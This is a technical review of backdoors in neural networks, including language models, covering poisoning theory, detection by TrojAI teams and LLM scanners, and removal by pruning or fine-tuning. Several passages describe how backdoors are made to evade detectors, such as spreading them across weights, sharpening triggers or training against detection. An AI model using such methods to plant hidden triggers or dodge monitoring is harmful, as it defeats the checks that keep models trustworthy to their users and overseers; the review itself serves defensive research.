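The comparison is fairer on the artificial data because both models had a clean accuracy of 0.93. With π = 0.01, the success rates were 0.70 and 0.33 at α = 5, and 0.08 for both at α = 1. In a separate test, Seddik and Seddik trained one ordinary network in both ways, and feature learning lowered the required trigger strength at every poison fraction. These results support the claim that feature learning helps the attacker, at least with a trigger of this kind.

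### Does this explain the 250 documents?

Seddik and Seddik offer their result as an explanation for why the number of poisoned documents needed to backdoor a language model is nearly constant. The two findings are loosely consistent, but neither follows from the other. The analysis models a single neuron, so it can't show how the required number changes with model size. It also assumes unlimited training data, so it describes the fraction of examples that are poisoned, not their number. The lowest fraction in the experiments was 1% of one class, or 0.5% of the training set. That is about 3,000 times the share of poisoned tokens in the training data of Souly and colleagues' largest model.

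Between the smallest and largest models that Souly and colleagues tested, the poisoned share fell nearly 22-fold. Taken literally, the formulas predict that the trigger would have to become 2.2 times as strong under feature learning, or 4.7 times as strong under lazy training, to offset this fall. Souly and colleagues used the same trigger at every size and did not observe a need for a stronger one.

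With a fixed trigger and *S* = 1.5, the formulas imply that a 22-fold cut in the poisoned fraction π would lower an attack's success rate from 90% to about 15%. The drop is the same for both kinds of training, because feature learning changes how trigger strength can substitute for poison but not how success depends on π once the strength is fixed. Larger models might represent the same string more strongly, which would offset the drop, but the analysis gives no reason to expect this.

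A small, constant number of poisoned examples is not always enough, so a theory of backdoors does not have to predict that it is. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), 50,000 poisoned documents, 0.01% of the training data, barely produced a backdoor in a 4-billion-parameter model, although this was a single training run.

### Directions that clean data leave unused

In the quadratic neuron's world, clean data vary in every direction, so the poison always has to outweigh some clean points. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, also analyse data that leave some directions unused. Their main result for linear classifiers is that a single poisoned example is enough, with high probability, if its length *r* satisfies

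*r* > ½ (*n*τ*R* + √(*n*²τ²*R*² + 4/*C*))

Here *n* is the size of the training set and *R* is the length of the longest clean example. τ is an upper bound on how closely any clean example aligns with the poisoned one, from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (parallel). *C* sets how heavily training penalises errors relative to large weights.

If *R* and *C* are both 1 and τ = 0.01, *r* has to exceed about 100 for 10,000 training examples and about 10,000 for a million. With τ = 0, *r* only has to exceed 1, however large the training set is. So if *C* stays fixed, a constant number of poisoned examples can be enough even in a purely linear model with no feature learning. The bound describes the worst case, and much shorter poisoned examples worked on real datasets.

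Peinemann and colleagues also prove that if clean data have zero mean and zero variance along the poisoned direction, the backdoored linear model gives exactly the same outputs on clean inputs as a clean model. In that case, the backdoor uses only capacity that the clean data leave unused. If clean examples have some component along that direction, the required length grows with their number.

*Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels* (Hayase and Oh, 2022) extends this idea to very wide networks. As a network's width approaches infinity, its internal features stop changing during training, and the trained network behaves like a regression based on similarity between inputs, as measured by the neural tangent kernel. Two inputs are similar if a small change in the weights that alters the output for one also alters it for the other.

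If an attacker adds one poisoned example *p*, the prediction for a triggered test input *a* changes by

(⟨*p*, *a*⟩ / ⟨*p*, *p*⟩) × (target label − clean model's prediction for *p*)

The angle brackets denote the inner product of the two inputs' features after removing every part that a combination of clean examples can reproduce. The poison therefore acts only through feature directions that the clean data don't use.

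Suppose the labels are −1 and +1, the clean model predicts −1 for both *p* and *a*, and the target is +1. If *p* and *a* each have a component of 1 along the same unused direction, the prediction for *a* rises by 1/1 × 2 = 2, from −1 to +1. If *p* has a fainter trigger, with a component of 0.5, and *a* is unchanged, the rise is 0.5/0.25 × 2 = 4. The fainter trigger has more influence because training must still raise the score for *p* by 2, so the model has to respond more strongly to each unit of the trigger. Seddik and Seddik don't consider using a fainter trigger in training, since theirs has the same strength in training and in use.

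Hayase and Oh's formula does not include the number of clean examples, so extra clean data would weaken the backdoor only by filling previously unused directions. The formula comes closer than the quadratic neuron to predicting that the number of poisoned examples needed is constant, but it assumes a model that fits every training example exactly. Souly and colleagues used about 20 training tokens per parameter, so their clean data may have left no direction entirely unused.

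Hayase and Oh used the kernel to design poisoned images for a network that distinguishes trucks from deer, with faint stripes as the trigger. Ten designed images gave an attack success rate of 72.1%, compared with 21.3% for ten ordinary poisoned images and 79.1% for a hundred ordinary ones. In the kernel model, a single designed image gave a success rate of 85.2%.

That result complicates the contrast between lazy training and feature learning. The kernel model is lazy in the technical sense that its features are fixed, yet it is extremely easy to backdoor. Seddik and Seddik treat lazy training as equivalent to a linear classifier on the raw input, but a neural tangent kernel can represent far more than that. Their π^(−1/2) law therefore applies to linear models rather than to every model with fixed features.

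Learned features still mattered for attacking the real network. The successful images were designed with a kernel calculated after the network had trained on clean data. Images designed with a kernel from the untrained network had a success rate of only 11.3%, and those designed with the infinite-width kernel 23.1%. However, the network learned these features by training to recognise trucks and deer, before any poison was present, whereas in the quadratic neuron the poison itself creates the detector.

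Unused directions alone don't make a model vulnerable. Hayase and Oh ran the same optimisation against a Laplace kernel, another standard measure of similarity, in which an example's influence fades with distance. The attack succeeded 11% of the time with ten poisoned images, while the attack on the neural tangent kernel succeeded 100% of the time with one. Both models had 93% accuracy on clean data.

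A few poisoned examples can create a backdoor only if the model extends what it learns from them to every input with the trigger. In a test on a toy dataset of 402 clean points and one poisoned point, a model with a Laplace kernel and one with a neural tangent kernel both fit the poisoned point exactly. The trigger then changed the prediction for every test point with the neural tangent kernel, but for only one, near the poisoned point, with the Laplace kernel. The Laplace model had the capacity to fit the poisoned example but treated it as a local exception.

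### A trigger as an ordinary strong feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that a network learns a trigger the same way it learns any other useful feature. In one experiment, they pasted hats onto photographs of cats and left the labels unchanged. A classifier trained on these photographs became more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. Triggers can also exist without an attacker, as when adding a tennis ball to an unrelated photograph makes a classifier trained on ordinary ImageNet data predict "tennis ball".

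*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* concludes that, without assumptions about natural data or about the attack, a backdoor can't be distinguished from a natural feature. If a hat predicts "cat" in the training images, it could be an attacker's trigger or an accident of who took the photographs. This conclusion applies to detection from the training data alone, so a defender who also knows where the data came from may have the information needed to tell the two apart.

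Khaddaj and colleagues also define how strong a feature is. Let *g*(*k*) be the model's average score for the given label on examples with the feature, when *k* of its training examples have that feature. The strength is the effect of adding one more:

*s*(*k*) = *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*)

A successful backdoor's score is low at *k* = 0 and high after all the poisoned examples, so the backdoor's strength must be large somewhere in between. To raise the score by 10, for example, 1,000 examples need an average strength of 0.01 and 100 examples need 0.1. This argument nearly restates the fact that a few examples suffice. It doesn't explain why a red square has such a large effect per example, whereas the kernel analysis at least offers a reason.

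Khaddaj and colleagues measured feature strength by training 100,000 small classifiers on random halves of a poisoned CIFAR-10. Scores on images with the trigger rose with the number of poisoned examples, while scores on clean images stayed the same. They then tested in eight settings whether the trigger was stronger than every other feature that was equally common in the data. Their estimate of the trigger's strength separated poisoned from clean examples with an AUC of at least 0.97 in seven settings and 0.61 in the other.

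In the exceptional setting, 5% of the data was poisoned, and the model had already learned the backdoor so well that one more poisoned example made practically no difference. When the researchers trained on random 30% subsets instead of halves, the strength reappeared and the AUC rose to 0.99. About 5% of the images were poisoned in both cases, which works out to roughly 1,250 poisoned images in each half and 750 in each 30% subset. This suggests that the number of poisoned images matters as well as the fraction, although the smaller subsets also contained fewer clean images.

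If a trigger is an ordinary feature, it should share capacity with natural features, as they do with one another, rather than occupy a separate reserve. It would then compete with them mainly over the network's output. A sticker on a stop sign has to outweigh the sign's shape and colour, but only when the sticker is present. That would explain why scores on clean inputs stayed level as the backdoor grew stronger, although the result is equally compatible with a backdoor in spare directions.

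## Does size make a backdoor harder to detect?

A defender often receives a trained network without its training data, and has to decide whether it contains a backdoor before looking for the neurons that carry it. Spare capacity could make detection harder, because a large network can spread the same backdoor over more weights. Much of the evidence comes from TrojAI, the US research programme on backdoor detection.

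TrojAI ran in rounds, each with its own task, such as classifying traffic signs or answering questions about a text. Research teams developed detectors using labelled clean and backdoored models, and the test team then ran the detectors on models it had withheld. The main measure was eventually AUC, calculated over whole models rather than single inputs; random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The programme had earlier relied on cross-entropy, which also penalises confident errors. Lower cross-entropy is better, and a detector that gives every model a 50% probability of being backdoored scores 0.69.

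### Judging a model by its weights

One TrojAI team's version of weight analysis looks for backdoors without running the network. It first reduces the network to a list of statistics for each layer or channel, such as the mean weight, the largest weight, the norm (the overall size of the weights) and the singular values. It then trains an ordinary classifier, such as a random forest, to separate the lists of clean models from those of backdoored ones.

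A layer's singular values σ₁, σ₂, … are the factors by which it stretches its input in different perpendicular directions, with the largest first. One statistic calculated from them is

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

A layer with ten singular values of 1 has a stable rank of 10. If a backdoor makes the layer respond three times as strongly in one of those directions, the stable rank falls to (9 + 9)/9 = 2. The Lipschitz bound of Zheng and colleagues relies on a similar effect in single channels, but it can be used without training on labelled models.

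Reese and colleagues report these results for the pipeline.

| Round | AUC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Malware detection I | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Object detection | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Reinforcement learning I | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| Natural language processing | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| Reinforcement learning II | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| Malware detection II | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| Malware detection III | 0.72 | 0.97 |

In the third malware round, the detector ranked models better than chance, but its probabilities scored worse than assigning 50% to every model, so it must have assigned very high probabilities to some wrong classifications.

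The rounds in the table differ in task, architecture and trigger as well as model size, so the table can't isolate the effect of size. The third malware round appears to be the one on network traffic, where the best result listed for trigger inversion, a completely different approach, was 0.71. That round was hard for both approaches, so the low score is weak evidence about weight analysis in particular.

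### Room to hide

Reese and colleagues give a reason why weight analysis may become less effective at detecting backdoors as spare capacity grows. When a task needs nearly all of a network, a backdoor has little room, and its changes to the weights stand out. But in a large network trained on a simple task, many weights hardly matter to the task. A backdoor can then consist of tiny changes to a great many weights, each too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation between models.

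In the earlier invented example, the neuron's weighted sum has to rise by 10 when the trigger sets all its inputs to 1. Training can achieve this by raising each weight by 1 if the neuron has 10 inputs, or by 0.001 if it has 10,000. Whether a detector can detect the change depends on how much the weights vary without the backdoor. Developers usually start wide layers with smaller weights, so the last column assumes less variation.

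| | 10 weights | 10,000 weights, same variation | 10,000 weights, less variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in each weight | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Ordinary standard deviation of a weight | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0032 |
| Change in one weight, in standard deviations | 10 | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| Change in the sum of all weights, in standard deviations | 32 | 1 | 32 |

A detector that looks for outlying weights would find only the backdoor in the first column. A detector that adds up all the weights would also find the one in the last column, because small changes in the same direction accumulate while random variation largely cancels out. A detector can therefore still find a thinly spread backdoor if it adds up the right weights with the right signs.

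It is hard for a defender to know which weights a backdoor changed and the sign of each change. In a real network, the changes follow the pattern of activations that the trigger produces in the previous layer, and the defender doesn't know that pattern. The defender can learn it from a set of labelled models if their backdoors resemble one another.

Another TrojAI method tests the last layer's weights for an outlier. It is based on the hypothesis that positive weights tend to accumulate in the target class's row of the weight matrix, because a universal trigger has to move every kind of input to that class. The method sums each row and applies Dixon's Q-test, which divides the gap between the largest sum and the next largest by the full range. If nine classes have sums ranging from 1 to 2 and the tenth has a sum of 6, Q is (6 − 2)/(6 − 1) = 0.8, well above the usual threshold of about 0.47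 for ten values. A backdoor that affects only one class of input might not produce such an outlier.

The capacity argument is about the share of a network that the task uses, and size is only a proxy for that share. Keeping the architecture fixed and making the task harder would test the argument more directly, perhaps with NIST's utilisation measure as a check on how much of the network the task used.

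### What happened as the models grew

For a fixed dataset and trigger type, Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis became less accurate as models grew. They call the trend plausible but warn against reading too much into it. Larger models produce more features, and a classifier with more features needs more example models to avoid overfitting. The comparison also mixes unlike architectures, and they suspect that backdoors leave clearer traces in networks like ResNet than in networks like VGG. (When Xiao and colleagues tried to locate planted backdoor neurons, the VGG networks were the easier ones. A backdoor may be easy to notice and still hard to pin down.)

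The shortage of example models could plausibly explain the decline in the detector's accuracy instead. If it does, building more models would restore that accuracy, and the backdoors would not be better hidden.

Results from a second form of weight analysis in TrojAI suggest that size matters even less. The method selects the 1,000 raw weights that best distinguish clean from backdoored models, then uses them to classify models with logistic regression. Its standard version had an AUC of 0.96 in one object-detection round and 0.52 in a later one. The earlier round used two architectures and a single dataset, while the later one used three architectures and several datasets. Since the task was the same, variety among the models probably explains more of the drop than their size. The same method reached an AUC of 0.99 on image classifiers that included vision transformers, and 0.97 on question-answering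 language models.

Most of those networks started from shared pre-trained weights, so a given weight had much the same role in every copy. In networks trained from different random starting points, equivalent neurons end up in different positions, so the classifier compares unrelated weights. For a five-layer digit-recognition network trained this way, the classifier's AUC was 0.54. Sorting the weights in each layer by value, which removes the effect of position, raised it to 0.87. For a vision transformer trained from scratch, sorting raised the AUC from 0.44 to 0.90. For ResNets that shared a starting point, sorting discarded useful information and lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80.

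This method can fail almost completely to detect a backdoor in a five-layer network, even one with little spare capacity, simply because the network's neurons are in an unfamiliar order.

### Searching for the trigger instead

Trigger inversion runs the network and searches for an input pattern that behaves like a trigger. The method that made it popular was *Neural Cleanse*, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019. For each class, it looks for a pattern *p* and a mask *m* that turn clean images *x* into images the network assigns to that class:

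*x*′ = (1 − *m*)*x* + *mp*

The mask sets how much of each pixel the pattern replaces. The search minimises the classification error for the chosen class plus a penalty on the size of the mask, so it tends to find small patterns. A backdoor's target class should need only a small mask, while an ordinary class should need a large one because the pattern has to overcome everything else in the image.

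Suppose the median mask covers 100 pixels, the median distance from 100 is 15 pixels, and one class's mask covers only 12 pixels. *Neural Cleanse* divides that class's deviation from the median, 88 pixels, by 1.4826 times the median distance, which approximates the standard deviation for normally distributed data. This gives 88/22.2, or about 4.0, which is above the threshold of 2 used to flag a possible backdoor.

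This test depends much less on where the backdoor sits. In the invented example above, the trigger raises the neuron's sum by 10 whether the change is in 10 weights or 10,000, and the search responds to that effect on the output. The gradients that guide the search combine the contributions of all the weights along the way. (Some variants first pick out suspicious neurons and then search for an input that activates them, so those do depend on location.)

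Size still affects scanning time, because every step of the search runs the whole network and *Neural Cleanse* repeats the search for every class. One TrojAI method, K-Arm, works on the most promising class at each step and reduces scanning time by 62% to 99%. In an object-detection round, existing scanners took about 50 hours per model, against a limit of 10 minutes. ODSCAN searched only near the objects in an image and finished in a few hundred seconds.

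Reese and colleagues describe trigger inversion as arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as models grew. In the later object-detection round, ODSCAN reached an AUC of 0.93, compared with 0.75 for the weight statistics and 0.52 for the classifier on raw weights. But the category is loose. The method that scored 1.00 in two reinforcement-learning rounds measured how sensitive a model's decisions were to its inputs, without reconstructing a trigger. The results therefore support methods that run the network more strongly than they support trigger inversion in particular.

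### Natural triggers and sharp triggers

Trigger inversion can also raise false alarms, because the search may find a natural trigger of the kind that clean networks contain. Ex-Ray, another TrojAI method, compares the internal features that a suspected trigger changes with the features that normally separate the two classes. If two people, Alex and Brian, differ only in their noses, a pattern that makes the network classify Alex as Brian by changing the nose features is probably natural. Adding this check improved the accuracy of one scanner by 17% to 41% and that of *Neural Cleanse* by 25%.

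An attacker can also make the trigger hard to find with a gradient-based search. Ordinary backdoors respond to inputs close to the exact trigger as well, so the gradient can guide the search towards it. An attack called GRASP makes the response change abruptly around the trigger, so the gradient provides little guidance. The attacker does this by training the network to respond to a narrower range of inputs around the trigger, and doesn't have to move the backdoor or spread it over more weights.

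A TrojAI team at Indiana University tried to work out what determines detectability in general. The team measures the distance *d* between the normal task and the task with the backdoor included, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If triggers almost never occur in clean data, its bounds reduce to approximately

*d* ≈ β*q* / (1 + β*q*)

Here *q* is the share of ordinary inputs on which the trigger would work, and β is the weight that training gave to inputs with the trigger, relative to the same inputs without it. With β = 1, a trigger that works on every input gives a distance of 1/2, and one that works on a tenth of inputs gives 0.09. The distance does not depend on the number of parameters. If it determines how hard a backdoor is to detect, a backdoor that works on few inputs is hard to find in a network of any size. However, the distance describes only inputs and outputs, so it does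 not capture any traces the backdoor leaves in the weights.

*BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) combines the two approaches for image classifiers. It adds worst-case noise to the neurons, much as Wu and Wang did for pruning, and uses the resulting shift towards the target class to improve a search for backdoor features inside the network. The defender doesn't need to know which layer contains the backdoor, but Wu and Wang's results suggest the noise has to be moderate.

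### Too many sentences to try

A classifier has a short list of possible targets, but a language model can produce any text, and the defender knows neither the trigger nor the target. *BAIT*, by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, gives the example of a seven-token target in a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. There are 32,000⁷ possible targets, or about 3.4 × 10³¹, and each would need its own search for a trigger.

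Searching for the trigger and the target together avoids this list, but tokens are discrete, so the search can't adjust them gradually as it would pixels. The trigger also has to work on many different prompts and produce every token of the target in turn. A change that makes the fourth token more likely may stop the trigger from producing the first. When Shen and colleagues tried four optimisation methods on a 7-billion-parameter model, the error kept fluctuating and none of the methods recovered the backdoor.

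They therefore searched for the target alone. During poisoned training, the same target text follows many unrelated prompts, so its tokens become strongly linked to one another. If the target begins with "Click", a defender can add "Click" to the start of the model's answer to several harmless questions. A clean model then continues differently for each question, while a backdoored model tends to continue with the rest of the attacker's text every time, even though none of the questions contains the trigger.

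The method tries each of the 32,000 tokens as the first word and follows the most probable continuations. It needs about 20 clean prompts and the model's output probabilities, but no access to the weights. On 153 language models, its average AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five adapted versions of trigger inversion. It also scored 1.00 in TrojAI's language-model round.

So the search was infeasible because there were too many possible outputs, and a better choice of what to search for largely solved the problem without shrinking the model. But this works only if the backdoor has a more or less fixed target. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code has no single sentence to reconstruct. Reese and colleagues still describe large language models as an unsolved problem despite the perfect scores, partly because an attacker can use an abstract concept or the course of a conversation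 as the trigger.

### Scanners for open-weight language models

Another TrojAI team also scored 1.00 in the language-model round by looking for memorised text, sequences whose second part is unusually predictable from the first. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) used a related idea to build a scanner for openly published models. They give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and let it write the message. The model often reproduces examples from its fine-tuning data, including poisoned ones that contain the trigger.

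In twelve backdoored copies of Phi-4-mini-instruct, most outputs that closely matched a training example matched a poisoned one. The scanner generates 510 outputs with different sampling settings, collects recurring strings, and cuts them into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. It puts each candidate in front of ordinary prompts and looks for three effects: the prompt's tokens attend little to the candidate, the output becomes less varied, and the output differs from the one produced without the candidate.

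*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* describes attention drift in BERT classifiers, where a few heads concentrate on the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues found almost the reverse in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where the trigger's tokens attended to one another but the rest of the prompt barely attended to them. Both can be true, since the Llama result is an average over all heads in eight layers and could hide a few heads that behave like those in BERT. A scanner tuned to one pattern could easily miss the other.

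Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that the company's scanner had a low false-positive rate on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. According to AI News, it detected 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Thirteen models are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 5%. At that rate, a test of 13 clean models would produce no false alarms about half the time, but a scan of 10,000 would produce around 500. The totals also don't separate small models from large ones, so they show that the scanner can work over this range but not whether it gets worse with size.

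Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that part of a trigger often activates the backdoor, so a scanner often doesn't have to recover the exact string. In a 270-million-parameter Gemma model, a single token of the trigger worked about half the time. Llama, with 8 billion parameters, usually responded to three or more of the trigger's five tokens, and the mid-sized Phi model was the least responsive to partial triggers. They saw no clear pattern with size. This is some evidence against the idea that larger models learn their triggers more precisely, but the models came from different families, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

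Spare capacity might even help this kind of scanner, because a model with more capacity can memorise more of its training data, including the poisoned examples the scanner needs to extract. The leakage results for Phi come from a single model size, so they can't confirm this.

The scanner also needs the trigger to be a recurring string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation idea on a backdoor that responds to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The test used one sampling setting rather than the scanner's 510, so it may understate what the scanner would find. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the scanner may miss triggers that depend on context, particularly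 if the attacker has trained the model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger. Microsoft's list of limitations includes backdoors with varied outputs, which are harder to reconstruct, and triggers that developers insert to identify their models.

Researchers still use weight analysis to look for backdoors. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, ranks every token in the vocabulary by a statistic of the fine-tuned weights, without running the model or training on labelled examples. In all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger. The vocabulary gives the detector a finite list of patterns to check, whereas a defender examining the neuron with 10,000 inputs has no such list.

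Both of Khilar's models have about 360 million parameters, so the result doesn't show that the trace survives in a model 20 or 200 times as large. An attacker can also disturb the trace. In eight models trained with a penalty against detection, the trigger still ranked first at some place in the network, but another token had the highest score overall. The weights still contained the information, but the rule for choosing among the places had failed.

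### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses cryptography to prove that some backdoors evade every efficient detector. Its first construction adds a digital signature check to an existing model. An input activates the backdoor only if it contains a valid signature, made with the attacker's secret key. If the signature scheme is secure, nobody without the key can feasibly find such an input (trigger inversion) just by querying the model. A defender who can inspect the network might still notice the signature check.

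The second construction remains hidden even from a defender who can inspect both the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple kind of model that computes a large set of random features and trains only the read-out. The attacker draws the features from a slightly different distribution that contains a hidden direction, then trains the read-out in the normal way. To tell the two distributions apart, a defender would have to solve a problem related to lattice cryptography that researchers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. The proof depends on this belief, which is unproven, like the assumptions behind most cryptographic proofs.

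The problem underlying this backdoor gets harder as the number of input dimensions grows, and every feature looks like an ordinary random one however many there are, so the protection doesn't come from surplus weights. The proof doesn't imply that poisoned data produces this kind of backdoor in a network whose features are trained. In this construction the attacker needs to control the random numbers, so a defender can rule the backdoor out by generating them independently and checking that the model uses them.

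## Can a backdoor be removed by cutting out the part that carries it?

A defender who suspects a backdoor can prune the neurons that seem to carry it, or fine-tune the whole network on clean data. Only pruning requires a fairly good idea of where the backdoor is. If finding the backdoor were the main obstacle to removing it, pruning with a good criterion should work clearly better than fine-tuning.

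### Nine defences against twelve attacks

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, tested 12 attacks on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Most of these attacks are designed to escape notice, either by using a nearly invisible trigger or by making the activations for triggered images resemble those for clean ones.

Four of the nine defences that change the network are pruning methods. Three choose what to prune using criteria from earlier sections: low activity (fine-pruning, which then fine-tunes the network), weight sensitivity and the Lipschitz bound. The fourth, RNP, makes the network unlearn its normal task and then recover it, which exposes backdoor neurons.

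The other five methods fine-tune the network. One is plain fine-tuning. FT-SAM looks for weights that still work after small changes, which also corrects unusually large weights. I-BAU searches for a single alteration that misleads the network on many images, then trains the network to resist it. FST resets the final layer and moves its weights away from their old values. BTI-DBF reconstructs the trigger and trains the network to ignore it.

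The table averages Xu and colleagues' results over the 12 attacks. Without a defence, the average attack success rate was 98.8% and clean accuracy was 93.4%.

| Defence | Attack success rate (%) | Attacks reduced to below 10% | Clean accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | 56.3 | 4 | 0.9 |
| Weight sensitivity | 15.8 | 8 | 1.9 |
| Lipschitz bound | 22.7 | 9 | 2.0 |
| RNP | 22.7 | 6 | 3.8 |
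| Plain fine-tuning | 42.7 | 5 | 2.0 |
| FT-SAM | 5.4 | 10 | 1.8 |
| I-BAU | 28.4 | 5 | 4.2 |
| FST | 30.7 | 5 | 2.1 |
| BTI-DBF | 38.0 | 6 | 3.4 |

Fine-tuning and pruning methods both leave a mean attack success rate of 29%, so these averages don't support Xu and colleagues' conclusion that fine-tuning methods generally work better. FT-SAM does far better than any other method, but plain fine-tuning does worse than every pruning method except fine-pruning.

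Xu and colleagues count an attack as failed if it succeeds less than 60% of the time, and each of the 12 attacks failed under at least one of the nine defences. That threshold is lenient, but FT-SAM alone brought all 12 down to 24% or less. Nearly invisible triggers did not protect backdoors from removal. A backdoor triggered by slight warping of the image worked less than 5% of the time after each of the nine defences, whereas one triggered by a visible blended pattern still worked more than 99% of the time after four of them. Xu and colleagues suggest that a faint trigger works only if the network responds to it very strongly, which makes the neurons involved stand out.

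The defences worked less well on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, where Xu and colleagues tested three of them on a different architecture. One attack's success rate stayed above 60% under all three. The Lipschitz criterion, which had cut the warping backdoor's success rate to 2.1% on CIFAR-10, left it at 99.8% on the ImageNet subset.

Xu and colleagues also tested pruning under ideal conditions. They ranked neurons by trigger-activated change, which requires the real trigger, and removed those above a cut-off. For each of ten attacks, some cut-off gave a low attack success rate and high clean accuracy. Removing the right neurons was therefore enough to disable the backdoor in these attacks, and fine-pruning probably did poorly because of how it chooses neurons.

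They then designed an attack to evade inspection of the parameters by spreading the backdoor over many neurons, so that few stand out. None of the nine defences removed it on CIFAR-10, and even pruning guided by the real trigger lowered clean accuracy. Xiao and colleagues had likewise found that cutting out a planted backdoor that occupied a fifth of each layer ruined performance on the normal task.

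### Choosing when to stop

Every method has settings that determine how much it changes the network, and a defender normally has to choose them without knowing the attack success rate. In *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, Song, Song and colleagues (2026) instead ran each method at several settings, kept the results with an attack success rate of 10% or less, and selected the one with the highest clean accuracy. Their figures therefore show what a method can achieve, but not how often it fails.

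With this selection, fine-pruning reduced the success rate of a patch backdoor on CIFAR-10 to 2.2%, and plain fine-tuning reduced it to 3.0%. In tests by Xu and colleagues, which used default settings, the same two methods left a patch backdoor with success rates of 71.7% and 44.0%. The two teams' networks may also differ in other ways, but the size of the gap suggests that much of the difficulty is knowing when a method has gone far enough.

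Even with the selection, neither plain fine-tuning nor NAD ever reached 10% against an attack that uses a different trigger for each image. NAD fine-tunes a copy of the network and then trains the original to match the copy's attention maps, which show where in the image its activations are strongest. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) had pointed out that it is unclear what the original can learn from the copy if fine-tuning doesn't remove the copy's backdoor.

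Dunnett and colleagues ran a much larger comparison of 16 defences against eight attacks, using a modified version of the toolkit from the benchmark *BackdoorBench* (2024). They varied the image set, the architecture and the fraction of poisoned images to get 288 attack scenarios, and gave the defender 2, 10 or 100 clean images per class. After 122,236 experiments, they concluded that most newer defences were not substantially better or more consistent than two early ones.

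They also measured how often a repaired network gives triggered images their correct labels, which the attack success rate doesn't show. Suppose that, of 100 stop signs with a trigger sticker, a repaired network labels 3 as "speed limit", 57 as "stop" and 40 as something else. The attack success rate is only 3%, but the sticker still causes errors on 43% of the signs.

The distinction matters even more for networks that detect objects in a scene. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested fine-pruning on several such detectors. In three of them, the attack success rate fell below 50% only after pruning had removed more than 50% to 70% of the neurons, and by then the detectors had largely stopped working. Pruning raised the success rate of attacks that make objects disappear, which is unsurprising because a broken detector misses objects with or without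 a trigger.

### Damage that the average hides

A repaired classifier can keep its overall accuracy and still lose most of its ability to recognise one class. If the classes are equally common, a loss of δ points in one of *C* classes lowers overall accuracy by only

δ / *C*

A loss of 52 points in one of 100 classes therefore lowers overall accuracy by 0.52 points, and gains in other classes can offset even that. Song and colleagues compared the accuracy of each class before and after repair, and the table shows their results for a patch backdoor on CIFAR-100. D3, the only method in the table not yet described, pushes the weights away from their backdoored values.

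| Method | Attack success rate (%) | Change in overall accuracy (points) | Loss in the target class (points) | Largest loss in any class (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 1.8 | −0.6 | 2.0 | 13.7 |
| Fine-pruning | 3.7 | −0.6 | 3.3 | 16.0 |
| NAD | 0.9 | −9.0 | 4.0 | 30.3 |
| Weight sensitivity | 5.7 | −1.9 | 52.0 | 52.0 |
| I-BAU | 0.8 | −4.6 | 8.0 | 29.0 |
| D3 | 2.1 | −7.7 | 2.3 | 29.7 |

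Pruning by weight sensitivity cost the attacker's target class 52 points. A likely reason is that some of the pruned neurons also helped the network to recognise genuine members of that class. A backdoor has to produce the target label, and the easiest way may be to use neurons that already produce it. Plain fine-tuning suppressed the same backdoor at a cost of 2 points in the target class, so the two functions were not inseparable. Pruning removes a neuron's useful work along with the harmful part, whereas fine-tuning can adjust its weights. (Song and colleagues repaired the same backdoored network three times in each setting, so another network might give a different figure.)

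Losses in other classes were common too. In 36 of 48 combinations of image set, attack and method, the target class was never the worst affected. Different methods also damaged different classes, and the typical overlap (Jaccard index) between two methods' most affected classes was only 0.22. Some of this damage may come from retraining on little data, since the defender had 5% of the training set, or about 25 images per class for CIFAR-100.

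### Backdoors that come back

A low attack success rate after a defence shows that the original trigger no longer works, but the network may still contain the parts that responded to it. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, tested this by briefly retraining repaired networks on 1,000 images, a few of which had the trigger and the target label. There were less than 1% as many triggered images as in the original training data, which is fewer than 25 for CIFAR-10 with a poison fraction of 5%.

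After five passes of retraining with a few triggered images, the backdoor returned in networks repaired by weight-sensitivity pruning and by FST, with average attack success rates of about 82% and 85% respectively. Clean networks given the same retraining kept a low attack success rate, so the triggered images were not enough to create a new backdoor. The repaired networks must have kept something that made relearning the backdoor faster.

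A defender can use the same procedure as a check on a repair:

1. Copy the repaired network, and get a clean network with the same architecture as a control.
2. Retrain both on a small set of clean images with a few triggered ones mixed in.
3. Compare their attack success rates on new triggered images.

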